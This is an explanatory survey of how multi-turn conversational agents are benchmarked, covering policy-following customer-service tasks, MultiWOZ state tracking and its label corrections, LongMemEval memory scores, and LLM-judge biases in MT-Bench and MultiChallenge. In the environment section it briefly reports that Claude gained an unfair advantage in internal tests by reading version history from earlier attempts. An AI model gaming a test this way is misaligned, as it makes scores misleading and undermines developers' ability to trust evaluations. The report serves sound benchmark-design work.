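# Benchmarks for conversational agents: what they measure and what they omit

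## What a conversational agent is and how one is tested

A conversational agent is a computer system that talks with a person over several turns and can take actions through other software during the conversation. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies use these agents in customer support and travel, where requests often end in a refund or a changed booking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule that lets developers compare different systems or versions of the same system.

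Programs that converse are much older than language models. ELIZA, from the 1960s, matched patterns in the user's text and answered from a script. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers of that period relied on satisfaction surveys and Turing-style judgements. When neural networks replaced the scripts, researchers began to measure how closely a generated reply resembled one that a person had written. That made some sense while the program produced only a reply. A program that can alter a booking may reply fluently and still make the wrong change, so testers have to check both the reply and the action.

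A plain chatbot only replies. If a user asks it to move a flight, it can explain how airlines usually handle changes, but it cannot open the booking. Other agents can act, but they work alone after a single instruction, searching or filling in forms until they finish. Because these agents typically do not adjust to what a user wants as the exchange unfolds, *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (Acikgoz, Qian et al., 2025) defines a conversational agent as one that can both converse and act. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, testers of such an agent must also assess the quality of the interaction itself.

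### Reasoning, monitoring and control

Suppose a customer writes to an airline that she needs to change her flight to Thursday. She has two bookings and does not say which one she means. Halfway through, she asks to add travel insurance. The airline has a policy, a set of written rules for the agent: it must check who the customer is, it must get an explicit yes before it charges a fee, and it cannot add insurance while modifying a reservation. (The insurance rule comes from a sample test case in Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*.)

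Acikgoz and colleagues sort the abilities needed for such a conversation into reasoning, monitoring and control. Reasoning means working out what the user needs and which steps will achieve it. The survey separates general reasoning, which happens entirely in the model's text, from agentic reasoning, which alternates with actions. Here the agent has to infer that it cannot quote a fee before it knows which booking the fee is for, look up both bookings, and then reconsider based on what it finds, perhaps that only one of them is for this week.

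Monitoring has two halves, one directed at the agent itself and one at the user. (It is the agent that does the monitoring; the term does not refer to people watching the agent.) The first half consists of:

- **Self-knowledge**, a grasp of what the model knows and what it has to look up. Thursday's departures are in the airline's database and nowhere in the model's training. The opposite fault exists too, and the survey cites work on agents that call tools they do not need.
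- **Self-correction**, the repair of mistakes. If the agent has opened the wrong booking and the customer objects to the destination, it should go back and start from the other one.

The half directed at the user covers user state, persona and emotion. User state is the running record of goals, constraints and facts already given, and it determines when the agent is ready to act. For example, the agent should not request a change until it has a booking and a date. Persona covers both the user's habits and preferences and the agent's own consistent character. A customer who always avoids early departures should see the afternoon flight first. Emotion matters if she mentions that she is travelling to a funeral, because a reply that goes straight to fare classes would be poor even if it were accurate.

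Control, in this scheme, means choosing and using tools correctly and following the operator's policy. It does not mean containing an AI system that might act against its developers' wishes, as it often does in AI safety. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request with a function name and arguments. For example, it might call a function for changing flights with the booking number and Thursday's date. The model can pick the wrong function, invent one, or fill in a booking number that nobody gave it. Even a correct call can violate the policy, for example if the agent changes the flight before the customer has accepted the fee. According to Acikgoz and colleagues, policy following is a well-studied problem in older dialogue systems, but builders of current agents often overlook it.

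The scheme classifies research, but the abilities overlap in practice. If the agent changes the wrong booking, the cause might be poor reasoning, a lost detail in the user state or a mistake in the arguments of the tool call, and a tester cannot tell which from the outcome alone. The survey covers only text, has no separate treatment of memory or planning, and leaves out the safety of agents in their interactions with users.

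### The parts of a benchmark

Koren and colleagues give a compact notation for benchmarks of the customer-service type. A benchmark is

$$B = (P, t_1, \ldots, t_n)$$

where $P$ is the policy and each $t$ is a task, meaning one test case. A task in turn has three components, $t = (d, e, i)$: a description $d$ of the user's situation and request, the expected behaviour $e$ of the agent, and the initial state $i$ of the database. For the flight change, $d$ contains the two bookings, the wish for Thursday and the later question about insurance, $i$ contains the airline's records before the conversation begins, and $e$ tells the grader what a good agent would do.

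The environment is everything the agent can act on, here the database and the tools that read or alter it. It has to return to the same starting state before every attempt. In some internal tests, Anthropic noticed its model Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the version history left from earlier attempts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, also ask developers to keep the answer key out of the agent's reach and to freeze the environment at release. If a test depends on a live website, any change to the site also changes the test.

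The agent being tested is a language model plus the software that passes messages to and from it and carries out its tool calls. A score measures the two together, so the same model may do better or worse with different software.

A test also needs someone or something to play the customer. There are four options, which differ in how much the customer can respond to what the agent does.

Some benchmarks use a recorded dialogue between people and have the model supply the next reply at some point in it. This is inexpensive and exactly repeatable, but the user's lines are fixed. If the agent asks a customer which booking she means, and the clerk in the recording never asked, her next line will not contain the answer. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, regard such static tests as a baseline that gives a less accurate picture of how a system performs.

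A **scripted user** is a program that produces the customer's side of the conversation by rule. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the agenda-based design, in which the program starts from a goal, derives a list of things still to do, and updates the list as the conversation proceeds. Hand-written rules fix which moves may follow which. Testers can see exactly why the simulated customer acted as it did, but they have to write rules for every new domain. Later designs used neural networks to learn the user's behaviour from data. This avoided writing rules, but it required enough dialogues to learn from and made the behaviour harder to explain.

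In tests with simulated users, a second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The simulator can answer unexpected questions in ordinary language, but it can also drift from its instructions or reveal more than a real customer would, in which case the agent's score partly reflects the simulator's behaviour. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) traces the shift from comparing replies with fixed references to analysing whole simulated conversations for task completion or user satisfaction.

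Human users can test an agent by talking to it, either as paid participants or as customers after its release. They make requests that its designers did not think of, but testing with them is slow and expensive. Because users behave differently from one another, comparing systems takes many conversations.

In a test with a simulated user, the testing software loads the initial database and the simulator sends the first message. The agent replies or makes a tool call, reads the result, and continues until the conversation ends. The software keeps a full record of the messages and tool calls, called the trajectory. The benchmark's grader then scores the attempt using the trajectory, the final database, or both. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers usually repeat each task several times.

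### Four ways of grading

The agent can fail at the flight change in several ways, which leave different evidence. It may say it changed the flight when it didn't, charge the fee before the customer agrees, or change the right booking and then quote the wrong fee. No single grading method reliably catches all of these errors.

One method is to compare the agent's output with a reference answer that the designers prepared in advance. This works well for tool calls, because a program can check the function name, booking number and date against the correct ones, and an agent that picked Wednesday instead of Thursday fails. Prose is harder to check because correct replies can be worded differently. "You're all set for Thursday" and "I have moved your flight to Thursday" share few words, and a strict comparison accepts only the one in the reference. Guan and colleagues list this penalty for correct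 replies that no annotator wrote down as a basic drawback of exact matching. Looser matching can accept bad replies. If the grader only searches the reply for "€60", it passes "there is no €60 fee", and it also passes a reply that lists every fee the airline charges. Zhu and colleagues warn against both errors. Designers can also require a fixed sequence of tool calls, but Anthropic found such tests too rigid, since agents regularly find valid routes that the designers had not anticipated.

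A final-state check compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in, regardless of what the agent wrote. It is the surest way to catch an agent that announces a change it never made, because the old flight is still in the records. The required state is hard to specify. Zhu and colleagues want the check to accept every state that a successful attempt could reach, so if two Thursday flights suit the customer equally, both must count. They also want it to cover records that should not have changed, such as her other booking. Even a well-made check cannot detect that the agent charged the fee without asking or quoted the wrong amount in its message, because the database is the same either way. An agent can also pass by doing nothing when the right response is a refusal. If the customer's ticket does not allow changes, for example, the correct final database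 is the same as the initial one.

Consent, explanations and tone appear only in the conversation, so designers assess them with a rubric, a list of criteria for the response. For the sample task from Koren and colleagues, the criteria might require the agent to request the user ID, explain that it cannot add insurance during a modification, and state when a refund will arrive. A person can apply the rubric, but the grader is usually an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge given the trajectory can detect that the agent charged the customer before they agreed, but one given only the messages will probably accept a false "your flight is changed", since nothing in the text contradicts it.

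LLM judges are also inconsistent and have known biases. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask for evidence of a judge's accuracy, its consistency with itself and its agreement with people. Koren and colleagues compared three LLM judges with one human annotator on a related job, rating 50 benchmark tasks, and found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.67, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The judges agreed with the annotator to some extent, but not closely enough to be interchangeable with them, and a comparison with one annotator doesn't show how closely two people would have agreed. Anthropic advises grading each criterion with a separate judge, letting the judge answer "Unknown", and calibrating it against human experts.

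Human preference needs no answer key. People compare two conversations, or two replies, and pick the better one. To turn many such choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system $A$ a strength $s_A$ and sets the probability that $A$ beats $B$ at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

A system that wins three comparisons in four thus has three times the strength of its opponent. Preference judgments pick up qualities that a rubric omits, such as a correct reply being faintly irritating. Mohammadi and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for naturalness and user satisfaction, though too slow and costly for frequent large-scale use. However, user preference is a poor test of whether an agent follows policy, because a customer will be delighted if the agent breaks the rules to waive her fee. She also cannot see whether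 her new booking exists. Feedback from deployed systems is also biased. Anthropic notes that it is sparse, comes from those who choose to give it, and leans towards severe problems.

In practice, designers combine methods. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund request in which one check looks for a processed refund in the database, another limits the conversation to ten turns, a third caps the amount in the tool call, and an LLM judge assesses empathy and clarity. The designers must then decide how to combine the results into one score. If every check has to pass, an agent that changes a flight correctly but is curt gets the same zero as one that cancels the wrong booking. If the checks are weighted, a high score for courtesy can partly offset the penalty for breaking a rule.

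### The choice of benchmarks in early 2025

Acikgoz and colleagues treat evaluation as a side topic, but an appendix to their survey compares eleven benchmarks as of April 2025. It compares them on four features, which are tool execution, several steps, several turns and real rather than mock programming interfaces. NexusRaven and Seal-Tools, which mainly test single function calls, have none of the four. TravelPlanner, in which an agent draws up an itinerary, has tool execution and several steps but no conversation with a user. The third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has every feature except tool execution.

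Of the eleven benchmarks, only τ-bench, which tests customer service under a written policy, combines tool execution with several steps and several turns. It lacks real interfaces and is the smallest, with 165 tasks; the largest, the Berkeley leaderboard, has 4,751. Acikgoz and colleagues judged τ-bench particularly well suited to testing conversational agents because the agent must use tools and follow a policy during a long dialogue with a simulated user.

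That judgement seems right for its date, but the table supports it less than the accompanying prose does. ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent opens cabinets and moves objects, also has a tick in the column for several turns, so the column apparently covers exchanges with an environment as well as with a person. The table has no column for policy following or for any of the monitoring abilities that make up a third of the survey's scheme, so a benchmark could have all four ticks without testing whether the agent notices that it has opened the wrong booking.

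## Keeping track of the user: MultiWOZ and LongMemEval

Researchers were testing how well systems track user state long before language models could call tools. An agent that loses track of the party size for a restaurant booking can still send a well-formed tool call with the wrong number. MultiWOZ, from 2018, tests whether a system can keep track of a user's requirements through a single conversation about visiting Cambridge. LongMemEval, from 2024, tests whether a chat assistant can answer questions about a user after dozens or hundreds of separate conversations. Both use stored conversations, so the system under test mostly reads what other people or models said.

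### The MultiWOZ dialogues

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 written dialogues collected using the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person plays the machine. One crowdworker played a tourist and another, the "wizard", played a clerk at an information centre. The tourist worked from a goal, such as finding a four-star hotel in the centre and booking it for three people and five nights. The software revealed the goal gradually so that the tourist would not put everything into one message. Some goals were impossible at first. A tourist might ask for Australasian food, learn that the area had no such restaurant, and switch to British food. A system therefore has to replace old values as well as add new ones.

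The clerk had a web form connected to a database of hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. To search the database, the clerk entered the tourist's requirements in the form, which kept its contents from one turn to the next. The form's contents also served as the label for that point in the dialogue, so nobody had to annotate the requirements separately, but any mistake the clerk made in the form became an error in the label. More than two workers could contribute to one dialogue, each reading its history first.

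A slot is one field of the form, such as the area of the hotel or the day of the train. The dialogue state is all the slots and their values at a given turn. A slot has the value "none" if the user has not mentioned it and "dontcare" if the user has no preference. Dialogue state tracking means reading the conversation up to some turn and producing the state.

### Joint goal accuracy

The usual score for this task is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot is correct. If $B_t$ is the correct state at turn $t$, $\hat{B}_t$ is the tracker's version and there are $T$ turns, then

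$$\text{joint goal accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{B}_t = B_t]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two states match completely and 0 otherwise. In the following example, the tracker confuses the number of guests with the number of nights.

| Turn | User's message | Correct new values | Tracker's new values | Whole state correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need a hotel in the centre. | hotel area = centre | hotel area = centre | Yes |
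| 2 | Book it for 3 people and 5 nights. | hotel people = 3, nights = 5 | hotel people = 5, nights = 5 | No |
| 3 | I also want a British restaurant. | restaurant food = British | restaurant food = British | No |
| 4 | Somewhere moderately priced. | restaurant price = moderate | restaurant price = moderate | No |

The tracker handled the last two messages perfectly, but the state accumulates, so the wrong party size is still there at turns 3 and 4. Joint goal accuracy is 25%. Slot accuracy, the share of individual slots that are correct, is 97.5%, because the MultiWOZ test data has 30 slots and only 3 of the 120 values are wrong. (A tracker that rereads the whole conversation at every turn might recover at turn 3. One that only updates its previous state probably won't.)

 

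On the real test data, the gap between the two measures is smaller than in this example but still wide. On the most recent corrected version of the data, the tracker STAR got 98.85% of slots right but only 73.62% of whole states. If errors were independent across 30 slots, we would expect $0.9885^{30}$, or about 71%, of whole states to be right. Requiring the whole state to be right is defensible, because an agent that books a table for five has failed a party of three even if it recorded the cuisine correctly. But the score doesn't distinguish one early mistake from several unrelated ones, and it counts a slot that hardly matters as much as the date.

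### Errors in the answer key

An all-or-nothing score is also very sensitive to wrong labels, and MultiWOZ had many. For *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) had annotators go through the dialogues again, which changed over 32% of state annotations across 40% of turns. In one dialogue, the user asked for a Turkish restaurant and the label appeared a turn late. In another, the clerk had entered "Thursday" as a train's departure time. Only about 2% of individual slot values changed, since most slots are empty at most turns, but one wrong value makes the whole state wrong.

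All five trackers that Eric and colleagues tested did worse with the cleaner labels, and the score of the best one, TRADE, fell from 48.6% to 45.6%. They suggest this happened because the corrections added many "dontcare" labels, which trackers found hard to predict.

Two further versions followed, and *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) reports that models performed about as well on it as on 2.1. The large change came with Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021), in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, who spent a month correcting the validation and test sets themselves and left the training data alone. They changed labels in 41% of turns and 65% of dialogues. Some of the old labels were plainly wrong, such as "Portugese", which failed any tracker that spelled the word correctly. Others followed a convention that no tracker could infer from the text, such as recording 10:15 for a user who wanted a train after 10:00. The joint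 goal accuracy of two trackers across the versions shows the effect:

| Version | SUMBT | TRADE |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 48.81% | 48.62% |
| 2.1 | 49.01% | 45.60% |
| 2.2 | 49.70% | 46.60% |
| 2.3 | 52.90% | 49.20% |
| 2.4 | 61.86% | 55.05% |

All eight trackers that Ye and colleagues tested scored higher on MultiWOZ 2.4 than on 2.1, by 5 to 17 points (STAR rose from 56.36% to 73.62%). Because the gains were uneven, the ranking also changed, with SOM-DST going from fifth to second and SimpleTOD from fourth to seventh. A developer choosing between those two by their 2.1 scores would have picked SimpleTOD, which was the less accurate one on 2.4.

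The new labels seem better. Five students compared the two versions on 50 dialogues and preferred the new label in about 20% of cases and the old one in about 1%. Some ambiguity will remain after any correction, though. A user who says the hotel "does not need to have internet" may want a hotel without it or may not care, and the form has a different value for each.

### LongMemEval's questions and histories

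MultiWOZ dialogues that span several domains average about 15 turns, and nothing carries over from one dialogue to the next. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests memory over a much longer period. It has 500 questions, each with its own history of dated chat sessions between a user and an assistant. The system processes the sessions in order and then answers the question.

The questions test five abilities: extracting facts, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, noticing updated facts, and abstaining when the history doesn't contain the answer. Fact extraction has three question types and the other abilities have one each, for a total of seven. The counts below come from *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the examples are illustrative.

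| Question type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact from the user | 64 | What breed is my dog? |
| Fact from the assistant | 56 | Which museum did you recommend for children? |
| User's preference | 30 | Can you suggest a film? (The user once mentioned hating horror.) |
| Several sessions | 121 | How many weddings have I been to this year? |
| Time | 127 | How long after the interview did I start my job? |
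| Updated fact | 72 | Where do I live? (The user has since moved.) |
| Abstention | 30 | What is my cat called? (The user has only mentioned a dog.) |

To write the questions, the researchers started from a list of 164 user attributes, had a language model draft a background and candidate questions, and then filtered and rewrote all the questions by hand. They broke each answer into statements of evidence and had two language models simulate a conversation around each statement. The model playing the user had to reveal the evidence indirectly. For example, a user who has just bought a car asks for help with insurance and mentions the purchase in passing. People then checked and edited the conversations.

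The researchers mixed the evidence sessions with unrelated ones, taken partly from further simulations and partly from public chat data. This let them make a history of any length, and they set two standard sizes. The smaller, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens per question (a token is a word or part of a word), and the larger has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, was the LLM judge and agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

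The original results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when given only the evidence sessions and 60.6% when given the whole of LongMemEval-S. The model had the relevant text both times, so the drop measures the difficulty of finding and using it among distractions. Llama 3.1 70B fell further, from 74.4% to 33.4%. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial assistants with memory features, using 97 questions and histories of only three to six sessions. ChatGPT scored 57.7% and Coze 33.0%, both running GPT-4o, while GPT-4o scored 91.8% when it read the full history. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on, and Coze often failed to record facts that the user had mentioned indirectly.

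### Scores in 2026

The best systems now score around 95%. In February 2026, *Observational Memory* (Barnes, 2026) reported 94.87% for a system from the company Mastra that runs on GPT-5 mini, and described this as the highest score on the benchmark up to then. The system compresses past conversations into a dated log that it keeps in the model's context. In August, *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reached 95.60% by searching a timeline, a graph of people and events, and a set of curated notes. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% on a measure it calls source-aware accuracy, using an open 27-billion-parameter model running locally.

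These differences are too small to rank the systems. The gap between the first two is about four questions in 500, and sampling error at this level is roughly one percentage point. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) also warns that vendors produce their published LongMemEval results themselves, each using its own method. Zhu and Wu point out that one competitor's headline figure measures whether the system retrieved the right passage, which is easier than answering correctly. The baselines also vary. Barnes describes Mastra's 84.23% with GPT-4o as better than giving the model only the evidence, but GPT-4o scored 87.0% with only the evidence in the original paper.

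It is harder to tell how much of a 95% score comes from the memory system. Zhu and Wu tested their system with eight language models, found that accuracy varied by only 3.4 points, and concluded that memory drives the quality. But Mastra's system gained more than ten points when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, testing six memory systems against plain retrieval on the same small open model. The memory systems use a language model to turn past conversations into summaries, facts or linked notes, while plain retrieval searches the original messages and passes the best matches to the model. The best memory system scored 64.0% on LongMemEval-S, and the best plain retrieval method scored 78.0%. With a weaker search component, the same retrieval method scored 63.2%, so a study that used only that component would have found a slight advantage for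 the memory system. When all the methods had the same search component and a fixed amount of text, memory systems did better on only one question type, abstention, by two questions out of 30.

In two other recent papers, simpler methods scored at least as well as memory systems. In *Memory Tax* (2026), plain retrieval with the newer model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82% with one search round and 90% with two, on a subset of 100 questions, while two trained memory systems scored 78% and 79%. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 65.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the model alone scored 66.6% when it read the full history. A LongMemEval score therefore means little unless the report also gives the model, the search method and the amount of text retrieved.

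*ATANT v1.1* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that a model able to fit the whole history in its context window can pass LongMemEval without a memory system. "Pass" is too strong, given the 66.6% above. (Zhou and colleagues' small model scored only 22.2%, although they also cut the oldest material to stay under 100,000 tokens.) But LongMemEval-S cannot distinguish remembering from reading a long text. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a successor led by the same researcher, uses histories of up to 115 million tokens so that a model can't simply read the whole history in context. The best system scored 72.5%. However, the 451 questions are about how particular websites work, so the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent keeps track of a user.

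### The limits of stored conversations

Even with better labels and longer histories, the user's lines in a stored conversation are fixed. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks for Indian food. The recorded clerk says there are five restaurants and asks about price, and the user answers, "Expensive would be great." If the system under test instead asks which part of town the user prefers, which is an equally good question, the next stored line is still "Expensive would be great." The system then has to continue a conversation that makes no sense, and it may lose marks for a question that would have worked with a real customer.

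This matters less for state tracking on its own, because a tracker only reads the dialogue, which is coherent as recorded. But it still hides how errors would affect a live conversation. In the earlier example, a live agent might have confirmed a booking for five people, and the user would have corrected it at once. In the recorded dialogue, the user never saw the mistake and moves on to the restaurant.

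To make MultiWOZ interactive, Cheng and colleagues trained a language model to play the tourist. Like an agenda-based simulator, it works from a list of unmet goals. The success rate of one system, MTTOD, rose from 85.4% with stored user lines to 91.0% with the simulator. The simulator also changed which system ranked first, with UBAR taking the top place. When they trained the simulator and the dialogue system together, with success as the reward, the rate reached nearly 98%. That figure deserves some suspicion, since the simulator may have learned to make the system's task easier, and the researchers found signs that this training made the replies worse.

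*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and rebuilt part of MultiWOZ for agents that call tools. It kept 89 scenarios with bookings in several domains, added simulated users (some of them deliberately uncooperative), and replaced slot matching with a check on the final state of the database. An agent no longer has to write out a dialogue state, but it still needs the right party size to make the right booking. The simulator has its own state tracker, which records what the user has already told the agent and stops the conversation from ending before the user has said everything.

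LongMemEval has a similar problem. Its 56 questions about the assistant's statements require a system to recall advice that another model gave. More generally, an agent that asks good follow-up questions would have drawn out clearer facts and had an easier history to remember. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by testing memory systems both in live conversations with a simulated user and on transcripts of another model's conversations. The best of ten set-ups in the live test came fourth on the transcripts. Its lead over plain retrieval shrank from 0.064 to 0.012, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect memory. The exact ranks are uncertain because the test had only 20 simulated users, and the ranking of the underlying language models changed much less. Still, the results suggest that comparisons on stored histories, including the one by Zhou and colleagues,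 may understate what a memory system adds when it works on the agent's own conversations.

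## Following instructions over several turns: MT-Bench, MultiChallenge and split instructions

A model can recall a user's nut allergy when asked and still suggest a walnut cake. LongMemEval mostly tests recall of stored facts, so it would rarely catch this mistake. Other tests check whether a model uses earlier turns properly in its next reply. MT-Bench (2023) adds one follow-up to each question. MultiChallenge (2025) ends longer conversations with a request that is easy to get wrong. A 2025 experiment splits ordinary problems into pieces and reveals one piece per message.

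### MT-Bench and its judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and maths. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another gives the function $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$, asks for $f(2)$, and then asks for an $x$ where $f(x) = 0$. Since $f(2)$ is 0, a model that looks back at its first answer already has the solution. (A model that doesn't look back can just solve the equation, so the follow-up hardly depends on the earlier turn.)

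Most MT-Bench questions have no single right answer, so GPT-4 acted as the judge. It either picked the better of two answers or scored each turn out of ten. A model's MT-Bench score is its average over all 160 turns.

To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, and they agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude about a third of the votes because they leave out ties, including cases where GPT-4's choice changed when the two answers swapped places. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant,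 so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer comparing two versions of one product should expect agreement closer to 70%.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the judges for biases, including position bias. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, to produce pairs of similar quality, and showed the judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude v1 was consistent in only 24% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75%. The test is a hard one, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order, and record a tie if its verdicts differ.

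*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* also tested whether judges favour longer answers. It took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 in 2. The evidence on whether judges favour their own style is weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The paper concludes that there was too little data to settle the question.

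More basically, a wrong answer can mislead the judge. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve such problems on its own. When it first worked out an answer separately and used that as a reference, the number fell to 3. This remedy doesn't always work that well. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judge models, the newer GPT-4o scored only 56.57% at picking the better of two responses, compared with about 50% for guessing, although its prompt also told it to write its own answer first.

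MT-Bench scores also depend strongly on style. When the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations, its score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, only rose from 35.2 to 37.3. They suggest that the model quickly learned a style that GPT-4 prefers. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 in 2023, which left little room for later models to show improvement.

### MultiChallenge

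Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) built *MultiChallenge* to be a test that the leading models would fail. The Scale AI benchmark has 273 stored conversations of up to ten turns, divided into four categories. The model writes only the reply to the last message.

| Category | Number | Example | A failing reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | A user planning a children's film festival rules out films with a UK rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films. | Recommends a film rated 15 |
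| Inference from earlier user information | 113 | While choosing a restaurant, a user mentions that his or her girlfriend has a nut allergy. The user later asks for desserts to make for her. | Includes a recipe with almonds |
| Versioned editing | 41 | A user changes a schedule several times, then returns to the plan from before the workshop's end time moved. | Edits the wrong version |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The assistant says to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later suggests that only choosing a book is left. | Agrees with the user |

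Instruction retention and inference from user information test whether the model keeps track of what the user has said, and the other two categories test whether it keeps track of what the assistant has said. However, other models wrote most of the assistant's earlier replies, with human edits, so a model can fail on self-coherence by contradicting something it didn't write.

To make MultiChallenge's conversations, one language model planned how to provoke a mistake, another played the user, and a model drawn at random from six leading ones replied. Human annotators then edited the results and kept a case only if at least three of the six models failed it. This selection partly explains the low scores at launch, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 41.4%, o1-preview scored 37.2% and GPT-4o scored 12.5%. The scores compare models on hard cases and don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary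 use. Accuracy showed no visible trend with the number of turns, so the difficulty didn't come from length.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found that a judge that read the whole conversation before marking the reply agreed with human raters only 37% of the time, less often than a coin toss would on a pass-or-fail question. The judge probably missed the same detail as the model it was marking, since a judge that overlooks the allergy will pass the almond recipe. For each case, the annotators therefore wrote a yes-or-no question that a judge could answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the dessert recipes contain nuts. With these questions, agreement rose to 94%.

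The improvement is real but smaller than it looks, because about 77% of the replies at launch were failures, and a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with people about 77% of the time. The method works because a person, not the judge, has the hard task of noticing that the allergy matters. (HealthBench applies the same idea to medicine, with criteria written by physicians.) The method's drawback is that a reply only has to meet one criterion, so a nut-free recipe passes even if the cake wouldn't rise.

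In February 2026, Scale AI revised 54 cases with debatable wording or criteria, about a fifth of the total, and made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports that the judge's agreement with people rose by more than 5 points but doesn't give the new level. If the old judge's agreement had still been 94%, the new one's would be almost perfect, so the old judge had probably become less accurate on the replies of newer models. Because both the cases and the judge changed, scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable.

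Gemini 3 Pro led the revised ranking with 65.67%. Scale Labs now lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 81.95%, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70% and Muse Spark at 75.52%, all above the 66% that Gupta and Siegel wondered might be a soft ceiling for then-current methods. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the three is uncertain. As of March 2026, versioned editing was by far the hardest category. The best model scored 57.5% on it, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 82% on inference from user information.

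On Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 56.02% without extended thinking and 37.15% with thinking at its maximum. The page gives no reason for the difference, and a fault in the run seems at least as likely as a real effect, which is a reason to be careful with single scores.

### Instructions split into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that tests in the style of MT-Bench treat a conversation as a series of separate tasks. Real users often begin with an incomplete request and fill in the rest as they go. To imitate this, the researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and split each one into short pieces. The preprint, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), illustrates the method with a school maths problem, whose pieces are roughly as follows:

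1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, the model can calculate an answer of 3 hours, but that answer is wrong. Eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving a net gain of 12, so Jay needs 5 hours. A model that has already answered 3 hours has to redo the calculation when the last piece arrives.

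GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces, reveals at most one per turn and chooses whichever fits the conversation best, so a model that asks about melting can learn about it early. The model under test isn't told that more information is coming. A grader checks every complete answer it offers, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. The best attempt counts, so the model gets several chances, whereas a single-turn test gives it one. The researchers inspected several hundred conversations by hand and found that errors by the simulated user or the grading software hurt the model's result in fewer than 2% of them.

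There are five conditions. The scores below are averages over four tasks (Python functions, database queries, tool calls and maths).

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Joined | All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Split | One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Split with recap | One piece per turn, then a final message repeating them all | 76.6 | 66.5 |
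| Snowball | One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |

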